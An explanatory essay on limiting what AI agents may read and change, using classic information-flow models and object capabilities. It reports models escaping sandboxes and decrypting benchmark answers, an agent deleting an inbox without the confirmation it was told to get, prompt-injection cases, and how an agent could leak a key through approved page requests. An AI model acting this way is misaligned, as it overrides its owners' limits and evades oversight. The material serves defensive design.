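# Separating what an AI agent may perceive from what it may change

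## What it means to separate seeing from changing

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, calling tools to read from and act on other systems, such as a mailbox, a folder of code or a company database. Whoever sets up the agent decides what it can observe and what it can alter. Observing an object means learning something about its state, and altering it means changing that state. A permission is an operation that the system lets the agent perform directly. An agent can have permission to observe an object without permission to alter it, or the reverse. For example, an accountant can let an agent read the ledgers but not edit them.

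Computer security has made this distinction since the 1970s. It is attracting new interest because methods for checking an AI model's goals are still imperfect, and a permission works the same way whatever those goals are.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into action. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the final answer. By then the agent may have changed the files substantially, and the edited files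 are often a coding agent's main output.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The model outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, and other code carries out the operation. A permission check can run between these two steps. For example, if the model outputs a call to delete a message, the code that receives the call can check whether this agent may delete messages and reject the call if it may not, however good the model's reasons sound.

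The enforcer is the software or hardware that applies permissions from outside the agent. It controls only the calls that pass through it. Codex, for example, has a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers the command-line tool that comes with Codex, but tools connected from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### Four combinations of access

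In 1975, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on secure computers for the US military, set out the possible combinations of observing and altering. Their names for the four modes, taken from Michigan Tech's teaching text *Multilevel Security*, appear here with some everyday examples.

| Access | Name of the mode | Everyday example | Example with a mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Execute | A courier carries a locked case | An agent starts the nightly backup |
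| Observe only | Read | A visitor studies papers in an archive | An agent summarises new messages |
| Alter only | Append | A voter drops a ballot into a sealed box | An agent files incoming faxes as messages but cannot open any |
| Both | Write | An editor revises a shared document | An agent sorts and deletes messages |

In the original computing examples, a login program has to read the password file but has no reason to change it. A program that changes a password must find the old entry and overwrite it. A program that adds a line to a system log doesn't need to see the earlier lines. The "neither" case is the most doubtful, because a running program can usually read its own code in memory, and Michigan Tech reports that some people think execute access therefore implies read access. The names and meanings of access rights also vary between systems. Just (2010), in *Security Models*,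 points out that some systems add a separate right to delete, and that on Unix the "execute" right on a directory lets a user read it.

Ordinary products already let users grant permission to see and permission to change separately. An outside program can ask a Gmail user for permission to view messages and settings, to send mail, to add messages to the mailbox, or for a broader set of permissions. OpenAI's dots are a current example among AI agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that they do read-only research in those apps between conversations. Changing something can require the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people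 in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### Three reasons to distrust an agent

The agent's own goals may be wrong. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the people or programs scoring it, and a model can end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have worked out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt the answers. It is hard to say whether this shows a wrong goal or too much zeal for a right one, but either way the boundaries left open a route that nobody had intended. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding such routes.

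Someone else may also hijack the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow that person's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring system to approve it. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, so the older attack called SQL injection has a reliable cure, but a language model receives the user's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

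The attacks have become harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers found in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring and includes a request for the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. Training has helped a good deal since. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5 or 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. But OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

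Agents also make mistakes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it acted without confirming. In her account, quoted by Fortune (2026), she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" and ran to the computer that hosted it because she could not stop it from her phone. Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, but according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds.

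Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when a harness shortens a prompt that has grown too long. The agent had permission to delete the whole time. "Confirm before acting" was a sentence in its prompt, and nothing enforced it.

A check on the delete operation would have stopped all three kinds of agent, because the enforcer can block a request to delete whatever the model's reason for making it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a security organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, defines its subject as excessive access that enables damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Anthropic sorts the risks differently, with a separate category for users who misuse the agent, but it also concludes that if passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can get them out of it.

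### The worst case as a ceiling

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $A$ be the set of courses of action that the permissions leave open to the agent, where a course means a whole sequence of tool calls and messages. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes course $a$, and $h(a)$ the harm that results. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{a \in A} p(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} h(a).$$

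The probabilities add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the harms, and an average cannot exceed its largest entry. The proof uses no other fact about $p$, so it holds for both a loyal agent and a hijacked one that takes the worst course every time. For the hijacked agent, the two sides are equal.

Trust is a belief about $p$. Training and instructions change $p$ by making bad courses less likely. Permissions change $A$, and removing a course from $A$ can only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker successfully, so a separate system limits how much any customer can receive. If the limit is fifty dollars, no customer can get more than that, however well they lie. David C similarly advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as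 bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools.

The formula depends on two conditions. First, somebody has to know what is in $A$, including the courses of action that run through other people and programs (an agent's authority, as distinct from its permissions). Second, the enforcer has to keep the agent inside $A$, so we still have to trust something, but it is now the enforcer rather than the agent.

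The ceiling also doesn't measure usefulness. An agent with no permissions is perfectly safe but does nothing, and the worst case greatly overstates the likely loss from a well-behaved agent. Developers therefore widen $A$ as their trust grows. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. By its account, failures have become rarer, while the damage that one failure could do keeps growing.

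### An email assistant

In this example, one assistant may read its owner's mail and write drafts, and a second may also send and delete mail. The harms below are invented.

| Course of action | Harm in dollars | Read and draft | Read, draft, send and delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job properly | 0 | Open | Open |
| Writes a misleading draft, which the owner sends | 200 | Open | Open |
| Sends an abusive message in the owner's name | 2,000 | Closed | Open |
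| Deletes the whole mailbox for good | 5,000 | Closed | Open |
| Forwards confidential mail to a stranger | 50,000 | Closed | Open |

The ceiling on loss is 200 dollars for the first assistant and 50,000 for the second. Suppose both are quite trustworthy. On a given day, each has a 1 in 100 chance of writing the misleading draft. The second also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the abusive message, a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the mailbox, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of forwarding the confidential mail. The expected daily loss is 2 dollars for the first assistant and 2 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 14 dollars for the second. A busy owner might accept the extra 12 dollars in expected daily loss to have the mail answered automatically.

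The risk changes when somebody is trying to steal the mail. Trust alone keeps the expected loss from forwarding below 200 dollars only if the chance of forwarding is under 200/50,000, or 0.4%. Anthropic measured attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 both above and below that threshold. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 50 dollars, and at 5%, the rate for a patient attacker, it is 2,500 dollars. Benchmark attacks are not attacks on this mailbox, but the gap shows how much the probability can rise when an attacker keeps trying, while the first assistant's ceiling stays the same.

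The lower ceiling holds only if the owner reads the drafts. An attacker who controls the assistant can put the confidential text into a draft addressed to himself. An owner who presses "send" without reading it has in effect given the assistant permission to send, and the ceiling goes back up to 50,000.

OWASP warns about almost the same case. A developer wants an assistant that summarises incoming mail, and picks a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious message then makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests three fixes: a tool that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a person who checks and sends each message.

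The first assistant is harder to build than the table suggests, because no permission on Google's list allows drafting without sending. The one that covers drafts is labeled "Manage drafts and send emails." A developer who wants the split has to give the harness both powers and show the model only a drafting tool, so the developer's code enforces the limit instead of Google's. Deletion is easier to restrict. Google's broad "modify" permission doesn't allow immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash, so the owner has a chance to recover the messages, which reduces the harm in the table's 5,000-dollar row to a nuisance.

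### Why permissions need judging together

In this example, an assistant that could send mail but not read it would have a ceiling of 2,000 dollars, and the one that reads and drafts has a ceiling of 200 dollars. An assistant with both sets of permissions would have a ceiling of 50,000 dollars, because it could forward confidential mail, which requires both reading and sending. Combining permissions can allow actions that neither set allows alone. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time may have good reasons for approving each and never consider the leak they make possible together.

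Bell and LaPadula met this problem with military files. A program with a high clearance can read a secret file and copy it into a public one, so stopping people from reading above their clearance is not enough. The read and the write each look acceptable, but together they violate confidentiality, the property that information reaches only those allowed to have it. Bell and LaPadula therefore proposed rules that restrict combinations of access.

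Integrity, the property that data and actions are influenced only by sources trusted to influence them, can also fail through a combination. OpenAI analyses attacks as combining a source, which is a way to influence the agent, with a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Reading a stranger's email is a source. Observing is therefore never quite passive for an agent, because whatever it reads goes into the prompt that produces its next action. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Meta's "Rule of Two" for agents likewise limits which risky properties an agent may combine.

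Dangerous pairs are easy to miss when an agent works across many apps. For example, an agent with permission to create calendar events can send text to an outsider by inviting them to an event. Fetching a web page can also leak data, because the request goes to whoever runs the site and the address can contain words from the mailbox. OpenAI lists following a link as an action that can serve as a sink, and has built a check for links that would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation. A tool labeled read-only may therefore still let data out (egress).

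Several kinds of evidence bear on how well the ceiling holds for capable agents. Proofs about information flow cover every possible course of action, but only within the simplified computer they assume. Designs from object-capability security, which ties each permission to an unforgeable reference to one object, show that finely divided access can be built. Arguments about confined agents with goals of their own can identify how a boundary might fail, but not how often. Experiments on agents measure how often boundaries fail, but only for the chosen attacks and tasks. Tests of what models can infer, whom they can persuade and what they can break into give a lower bound on those abilities, since a model that fails a test might pass with better tools or more attempts. Data from deployed products show which restrictions people will put up with. An incident proves that a failure is possible,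 but usually doesn't show how common it is.

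## What formal models of information flow prove

A proof about information flow requires a mathematical model of the computer and an exact definition of what must not happen. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula set out to supply these for computer security in general. The rules that grew out of their work follow the way armed forces handle secret documents.

### Two files and a text editor

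In the Bell–LaPadula model, every file and every running program has a label, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Write $L(x)$ for the label of $x$. There are two rules:

- **No reading up:** a program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $L(s) \ge L(o)$.
- **No writing down:** a program $s$ may write to a file $o$ only if $L(s) \le L(o)$.

The first rule is nearly enough for people reading paper, but not for programs that can copy what they read. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) gives an example. Tom has a confidential file, PRIVATE, which he lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, the editor copies PRIVATE into a second file and gives Harry permission to read it, so Harry gets the contents without opening PRIVATE. The system allows each step because Dick's editor may read PRIVATE and create files,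 and whoever creates a file may share it.

Now suppose that Tom and Dick have Secret clearance, Harry has none, and PRIVATE is labelled Secret. If the editor runs at the Secret level, the second rule forces its copy to be Secret or higher, and the first rule keeps Harry out of it. If Dick runs the editor at the Unclassified level, it can't read PRIVATE in the first place. What Harry hid in the editor makes no difference. In general, if a program $p$ reads file $a$ and writes file $b$, then

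$$L(a) \le L(p) \le L(b),$$

so the contents can only move to a file with the same label or a higher one. A chain of several programs just makes a longer chain of inequalities. The rules separate levels, though, not people. As Sandhu notes, they would not stop Harry if he also had Secret clearance.

Formal models also have odd results. Young (2020), in *Policies and Channels*, points out that a general with Top Secret clearance can't email marching orders to a foot soldier, while a corporal with no clearance may overwrite the war plan. The general can send the orders by logging in at a lower level, but the program he uses there must not remember anything secret. Michigan Tech notes that a program that gives up access to a file must also lose whatever it read from the file, in memory or anywhere else. To do this, an AI agent would have to start again with an empty prompt.

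Bell and LaPadula's rules come with a theorem that if a system starts in a state that obeys them, and every step preserves obedience, then every later state obeys them too. Hook (2008), in *Bell LaPadula*, describes a counterexample by the computer scientist John McLean, called System Z, which satisfies the theorem but still leaks information. A low-level user who wants a high-level file asks the system to relabel it as low. The system does so, and the user reads the file without breaking the rules. The usual repair is to freeze the labels while the system runs, or to allow only changes that fit a stated policy. This doesn't solve the broader problem that the rules govern access, whereas their users wanted to keep secrets from leaking.

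### The rules turned upside down

The example of the corporal and the war plan shows a problem of integrity, which Kenneth Biba addressed in the 1970s by reversing both rules. Let $I(x)$ be an integrity label, higher for things that deserve more trust. A program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $I(s) \le I(o)$ and write to it only if $I(s) \ge I(o)$. These rules stop a program that handles strangers' web pages from editing the payroll, and stop the payroll program from reading those pages.

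A less obvious rule restricts what a program may observe to protect what it may alter. Prompt injection exploits the absence of this restriction.

Biba also described a less strict version, in which a program may read anything but its integrity label drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The program can then lose access to files it needs and have to restart to regain it. David C passes on a similar rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges to match what it reads.

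Sandhu points out that the two models are mathematically the same, since each lets information flow in only one direction through the levels. Trouble starts when a designer uses a single set of labels for both. Here is what a program at the Secret level may do:

| File's label | Bell–LaPadula | Biba | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Write only | Read only | Nothing |
| Secret | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
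| Unclassified | Read only | Write only | Nothing |

Reading now requires both $L(s) \ge L(o)$ and $L(s) \le L(o)$, so the labels must be equal, and the same is true for writing. No information can pass between levels. This is very secure, but most organisations need their departments to exchange some information.

The remedy is to give everything two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. A railway timetable is public but must be accurate, so it has low confidentiality and high integrity. A police file of anonymous tips has the opposite labels, because the tips are confidential but might be false. A program with high confidentiality and high integrity may read the timetable but not change it, and may add to the file of tips but not read it. Two of the unequal kinds of access, observe-only and alter-only, therefore follow from the labels, and nobody has to set them for each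 file.

Real offices still need exceptions to information-flow rules. Sandhu describes a scheme that Steven Lipner designed for commercial data processing. Lipner used nine of the 192 possible label combinations, and he still had to let the system control programs write to objects with lower labels.

### How labels combine

Military security levels are ranked, but a hospital's medical and financial records are different categories, with neither ranked above the other. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a general model that covers both cases. It defines a policy by a set of labels, a relation $\rightarrow$ for the flows the policy allows, and an operation $\oplus$ for combining labels.

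One of her examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories. Information may flow from label $A$ to label $B$ if $B$ contains every category in $A$, and combining two labels means taking all the categories in either. A summary that draws on medical and financial records therefore gets the label {medical, financial}, and may go only into files that carry at least both. In general, a program may put a value computed from $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into $b$ only if

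$$L(a_1) \oplus \dots \oplus L(a_n) \rightarrow L(b).$$

Labels of this kind form a lattice, so any two of them have a single lowest label into which both can flow. Denning argued that this structure follows from what flow means. For example, if information may flow from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, the policy should also allow it to flow from $A$ to $C$, because a program can move it there in two steps. With $n$ categories there are $2^n$ possible labels, but few get used. Sandhu cites a military lattice that uses 21 of 1,024 possible labels.

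Keeping the labels right is hard because information can flow into a variable even when the program doesn't write to it. For example, if $b$ starts at 1 and the program runs "if $a$ is 0, set $b$ to 0", anyone who can see $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was 0, even if the program never wrote to $b$. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

She shows how a short program by J. S. Fenton defeats a monitor that updates labels only when a value changes. In the program, $a$ is a secret that is either true or false, and $b$ and $c$ start as false with public labels.

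1. If $a$ is false, set $c$ to true.
2. If $c$ is false, set $b$ to true.

If $a$ is true, the first step does nothing, so $c$ stays false and public. The second step then sets $b$ to true, still with a public label. If $a$ is false, $c$ becomes true and the monitor marks it secret, but the second step does nothing, so $b$ stays false and public. In both cases, $b$ ends up with the same value as the secret $a$ but is labeled public.

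Denning's solution was to examine the program before it runs, including both branches of every "if". This also stops a program from leaking a secret through its rule violations. If a monitor only blocks violations at run time, the program can attempt them in a pattern that encodes the secret, and its owner can decode it from the log of failed attempts. But nobody can examine the branches of a large language model in this way, so a system that labels an AI agent's data has to assume that everything in the prompt may have influenced everything in the output.

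### Noninterference

McLean's System Z and Fenton's program both satisfy a plausible set of rules while leaking. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided the problem by defining the goal and leaving the mechanism open. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user or program that issued it. Let $\text{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence with all the commands from group $G$ deleted, and let $\text{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees at the end. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

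$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(\text{purge}_G(w)) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

In words, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first group had never done anything.

Suppose a computer has 10 gigabytes of free disk space. A secret program creates a one-gigabyte file, and then a public program checks how much space is left and gets 9 gigabytes. Without the secret program's command, it would have gotten 10. This difference means the secret program interferes with the public one, even though the public program never opened a secret file. A designer could fix this by giving each program its own fixed share of the disk.

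The definition holds regardless of a program's goals or ability. These affect only which commands the program issues, and the equation must be true "for every $w$", that is, for all possible commands. In the worst-case formula, no course of action in $A$ gets any information to the second group, so a program that is better at choosing from $A$ still can't get any through.

Checking infinitely many sequences sounds impossible, but Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a theorem that reduces the work to single steps. First decide, for each observer, which states of the machine look the same. Then check three conditions:

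1. States that look the same to an observer give that observer the same outputs.
2. If two states look the same, they still look the same after the same action happens in both.
3. An action by anyone who must not interfere with the observer leaves the state looking the same as before.

The full and purged sequences run side by side from the same starting state. If both contain the next action, the second condition ensures that the resulting states still look alike. If only the full sequence contains it, the third condition ensures this. At the end, the first condition makes the outputs equal.

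The same equation covers integrity if $G$ is a group of strangers and $G'$ is everyone who relies on the payroll. But the equation can be too strict. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the example of a stream cipher, which scrambles a message with a stream of secret bits. The scrambled text changes whenever the secret input changes, which counts as interference even if nobody without the key can learn anything from it. A weaker definition, nondeducibility, requires only that the observer can't work out the secret for certain. A system that leaves the observer 99% sure still meets this definition, and Hook calls nondeducibility "hopelessly weak".

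### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already asked how many routes such a proof would have to cover. A customer gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the service did its job badly, but will usually see no sign if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson wanted to let any program run while preventing it from leaking data.

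Some of the routes are obvious, such as saving the data in the owner's folder or sending the owner a message. A less obvious one is the bill that the owner has to receive, because the service can encode data in the amount. The service can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine measures the changes in its own speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody designed to carry information, "covert channels."

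In one of his examples, a service leaks data using only permission to read. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service can open and close such a file in a pattern, and an outside program that keeps trying to write to it learns one bit from each attempt, depending on whether the file is locked. Giving the service a private copy to read prevents the leak, because its reading no longer affects whether the outside program can write.

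Cutting the service off from every other program would work, but Lampson thought it impractical. He proposed letting the customer decide everything an outsider could observe, including the bill and the running speed. The operating system would then enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. Since this may be inefficient, a customer could settle for limiting how many bits get out. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

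Later work also found covert channels hard to close. According to Purdue University, Lipner considered in 1975 giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. But users would still have a sense of time from outside the computer, and he concluded that closing the channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. Sandhu says covert channels can carry up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to reduce their capacity.

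### How a request to read sends a message

An agent that has seen a secret key might be allowed to use the internet only to fetch pages from a list of 1,024 approved addresses on one site. It couldn't fill in a form or add words to an address, but whoever runs the site could see which pages it requested and in which order.

Choosing one address out of 1,024 conveys $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. With $n$ requests and $m$ addresses there are $m^n$ possible sequences, which can carry $n \log_2 m$ bits. Sending a 256-bit key therefore takes 26 requests, since 25 would carry only 250 bits. A filter that searches the text of the links for secrets would find nothing, because every address was on the list before the agent saw the key.

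Shortening the list helps surprisingly little:

| Approved addresses | Bits per request | Requests to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 256 |

Cutting the number of addresses an agent can request from a million to a thousand only doubles the number of requests it needs to send the same information. Even with one address, the agent can signal through whether and when it makes a request.

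Noise doesn't solve the problem either. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get a message through using any nonzero effect on the system, however small. If interference flips each one-bit signal 11% of the time, the capacity falls to about half a bit per signal, so sending the key takes roughly 512 signals instead of 256, plus some extra for imperfect coding.

Limiting capacity protects large secrets much better than small ones. A one-gigabyte mailbox contains 8 billion bits. At 10 bits per request and one request per second, sending all of it would take about 25 years, while sending a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds. Proposals for oracles, AI systems that may answer only in a few bits, are based on the same arithmetic.

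The designer can instead apply Lampson's idea and remove the agent's choice of which pages to request. If the enforcer downloads all 1,024 pages every night and the agent reads the local copies, the outside requests are the same whatever the agent does. The agent can then read everything on the list without sending information out through its choices.

### Proofs about a real kernel

The best-known working system for which such properties have been proved is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code behaves as its specification requires. Separate proofs of integrity and confidentiality followed.

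The 2011 integrity proof for seL4 puts an upper limit on what each program can alter, given its access rights, which seL4 represents as object capabilities. It also limits how those rights can spread between programs. The 2013 confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. If the policy allows no flow from one partition of the system to another, nothing the first does affects what the second can observe in the modelled state.

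The confidentiality proof was harder than the integrity proof because confidentiality is defined by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Integrity can fail in a single run, when a program writes where it shouldn't, so the seL4 team could check it one run at a time. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend not to survive the usual process of turning a model into a program step by step. For example, if a specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1 in some situation, a programmer could satisfy it by returning a bit of somebody's password. The seL4 team had to remove choices of this kind from the parts of the specification that a partition could observe.

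The 2013 proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code work as the model describes. For some processors, later work checked the compiled program against the C code, which removed the need to assume the compiler is correct. The proof also assumes that whoever sets up the system assigns access rights correctly and prevents devices from bypassing the kernel and writing directly to memory.

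The theorem covers timing only partly. The kernel gives each partition fixed turns, so a program can't signal to another by finishing its turn early. But the model has no clock and no processor caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data, so the theorem doesn't cover signals sent through a shared cache. One program can push another's data out of the cache, and the second can detect that its next read takes longer. The developers have since worked on what they call time protection, which divides or clears the caches and adds delay so that every switch between partitions takes the same time.

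### Letting information out on purpose

A system that satisfied noninterference everywhere would be useless for many jobs. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the real one. A doctor's assistant that may never release medical information can't write a referral letter. Useful systems need declassification, a deliberate, approved release of information that the labels would otherwise block.

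The old solution was to exempt certain trusted programs from the rules. Goguen and Meseguer thought this needlessly dangerous and wanted a precise policy for each of them. In Rushby's example of such a policy, information may flow from Top Secret to a downgrader, and from the downgrader to Confidential, but never directly from Top Secret to Confidential. This breaks Denning's assumption that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C, so the definition of noninterference has to change. A Top Secret action may now affect the Confidential level, but only if the downgrader acts in between.

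A proof of this kind establishes that everything goes through the downgrader, but not that the downgrader releases the right things. Rushby says of a similar design that this is a separate problem. In Young's version, a trained person inspects each document before release, but Young adds that a sophisticated enough program might fool the inspector by hiding data inside something that looks innocent.

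Another danger with an AI agent is that someone else may steer what it releases. Suppose an assistant has approval to tell a supplier the total of one invoice, but hidden text in the supplier's email causes it to send the total of a competitor's invoice instead. The declassification was approved and the assistant used the correct channel, but it disclosed the wrong secret.

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, a condition that excludes this. An attacker who can interfere with the system must learn no more than one who only watches it. Untrusted input therefore must not affect whether information is released or which information is released. In the invoice example, the owner would pick the invoice before the assistant read the email, and other code would fetch the figure. Confidentiality here depends on integrity, so a designer can't settle the two separately.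 The condition still allows unwise releases, such as when an owner freely decides to publish the whole ledger.

Without declassification, labels tend to grow stricter until programs can no longer do their work. Combining two labels never gives a lower one, and some of the early systems that Denning describes never lowered a program's label. Suppose 2% of the messages in a mailbox are confidential, scattered at random, and an assistant takes on the label of everything it reads. It can keep reading, but the chance that it may still write to the public is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, after 50 messages, and under 2% after 200. Biba's softer rule also restricts programs as they read, because each untrustworthy page lowers a program's integrity and so reduces the number of files it may change.

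Designers can slow this down by using narrower labels or by starting a fresh agent for each task. Otherwise somebody has to approve releases, and the more often the labels block harmless work, the more approvals are needed. A person who has approved 200 harmless messages may not read the next one closely.

### Hardware, missing channels and people

Denning observed that a hardware fault can make a certified program insecure. Hardware can also leak information while working as designed. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the operating system's memory. To save time, the processors ran some instructions early, and these left traces in the cache even when their results were discarded. A proof that assumed the hardware kept that memory hidden would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to those processors.

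Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge some of their model's omissions. Their function $\text{out}$ covers everything the system shows to a user, but users may learn things by other means. The model also leaves out what a user can infer from permitted information. If a company publishes its total payroll every month and hires one person in June, anyone can subtract May's total from June's to get the new employee's salary, provided nobody else's pay changed. This can happen even when the labels are correct. A more capable agent will find more such inferences, and a proof about labels does not limit how many.

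A different difficulty arises when a person is part of the system. Suppose an agent may write reports for Alice, and only Alice may make payments. In Rushby's terms, information may flow from the agent to Alice and from Alice to the bank, but not directly from the agent to the bank. A proof can establish that the agent moves money only through Alice, but not what she will do after reading a persuasive report, because no one has written down rules for how her payments depend on the reports.

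## How object capabilities divide reading from writing

Bell and LaPadula's rules need a label on every file and program, and a central check that compares the labels. In object-capability security, which uses no labels, a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to that object, and each reference permits only certain operations. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes an operating system of this kind that had supported commercial services since 1983. The paper argues that the system's security depends on which programs can reach which objects, so a reviewer should check those connections.

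### References that carry their own permission

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits certain operations on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes two ways a capability differs from a house key, to which it is often compared. A capability leads straight to its object, so its holder doesn't have to search for the object as someone with a key has to find the right door. A program can also pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, whereas people can give copies of a key to anyone.

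This limit on passing references can keep programs isolated from each other. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) describes a model in which a program starts with the references its creator gives it. It gets others only by creating objects or by receiving references in messages, and it can send messages only to objects it has references to. Alice can therefore give Bob a reference to Carol only if she already has references to both. If a system splits into two groups with no references between them, the groups stay isolated whatever their programs do, because passing a reference between them would take a message, and sending that message would require a reference that neither group has.

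Most computers instead use ambient authority, which lets a program use any of its user's rights without specifying which one. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program cp two file names. Because cp opens the files itself, it needs permission to read and write every file the user might name. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the user's command shell opens both files and passes cat one connection for reading and one for writing. For this job cat needs no other access to files, although on an ordinary Unix system it still has all the user's rights.

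An AI coding agent that runs under its user's login is in the same position as "cp". The user may ask it to fix one file, but $A$, the set of courses of action open to it, still includes changing every other file the user can edit.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can cause damage even when every program works as its programmer intended. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

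1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name BILL.
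5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The user could not have altered BILL directly, but the compiler could, only because it held a licence meant for writing its statistics. Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acted for both the user and Tymshare. It was confused because it could not specify to the operating system whose permission it was using.

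The obvious fixes had problems. The compiler could refuse to send output to SYSX, but some users might have good reasons to write there, and the compiler's programmers had finished the code before the name SYSX existed. The compiler could instead refuse to write to the file named BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of permission, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

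With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to STAT from the start, and the user passes it a reference to the output file. It uses the STAT reference to write statistics and the user's reference to write debugging output. A user with no reference to BILL cannot pass one, and typing the name has no effect because the compiler no longer looks up names. The programming blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's advice, "don't separate designation from authority", which means that whatever identifies the file should also carry the permission to use it.

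An agent that reads strangers' mail is also a deputy, and prompt injection tries to confuse it. Such an agent can be given capabilities even though a language model can only output text. KeyKOS programs never handle capabilities directly. Rajunas and colleagues explain that a program gives the number of the slot that holds the capability, and the kernel looks it up. A harness could look up slot numbers in the agent's tool calls the same way. If a stranger's email told the agent to overwrite the payroll, and none of the agent's slots gave access to the payroll, the agent would have no way to express the request.

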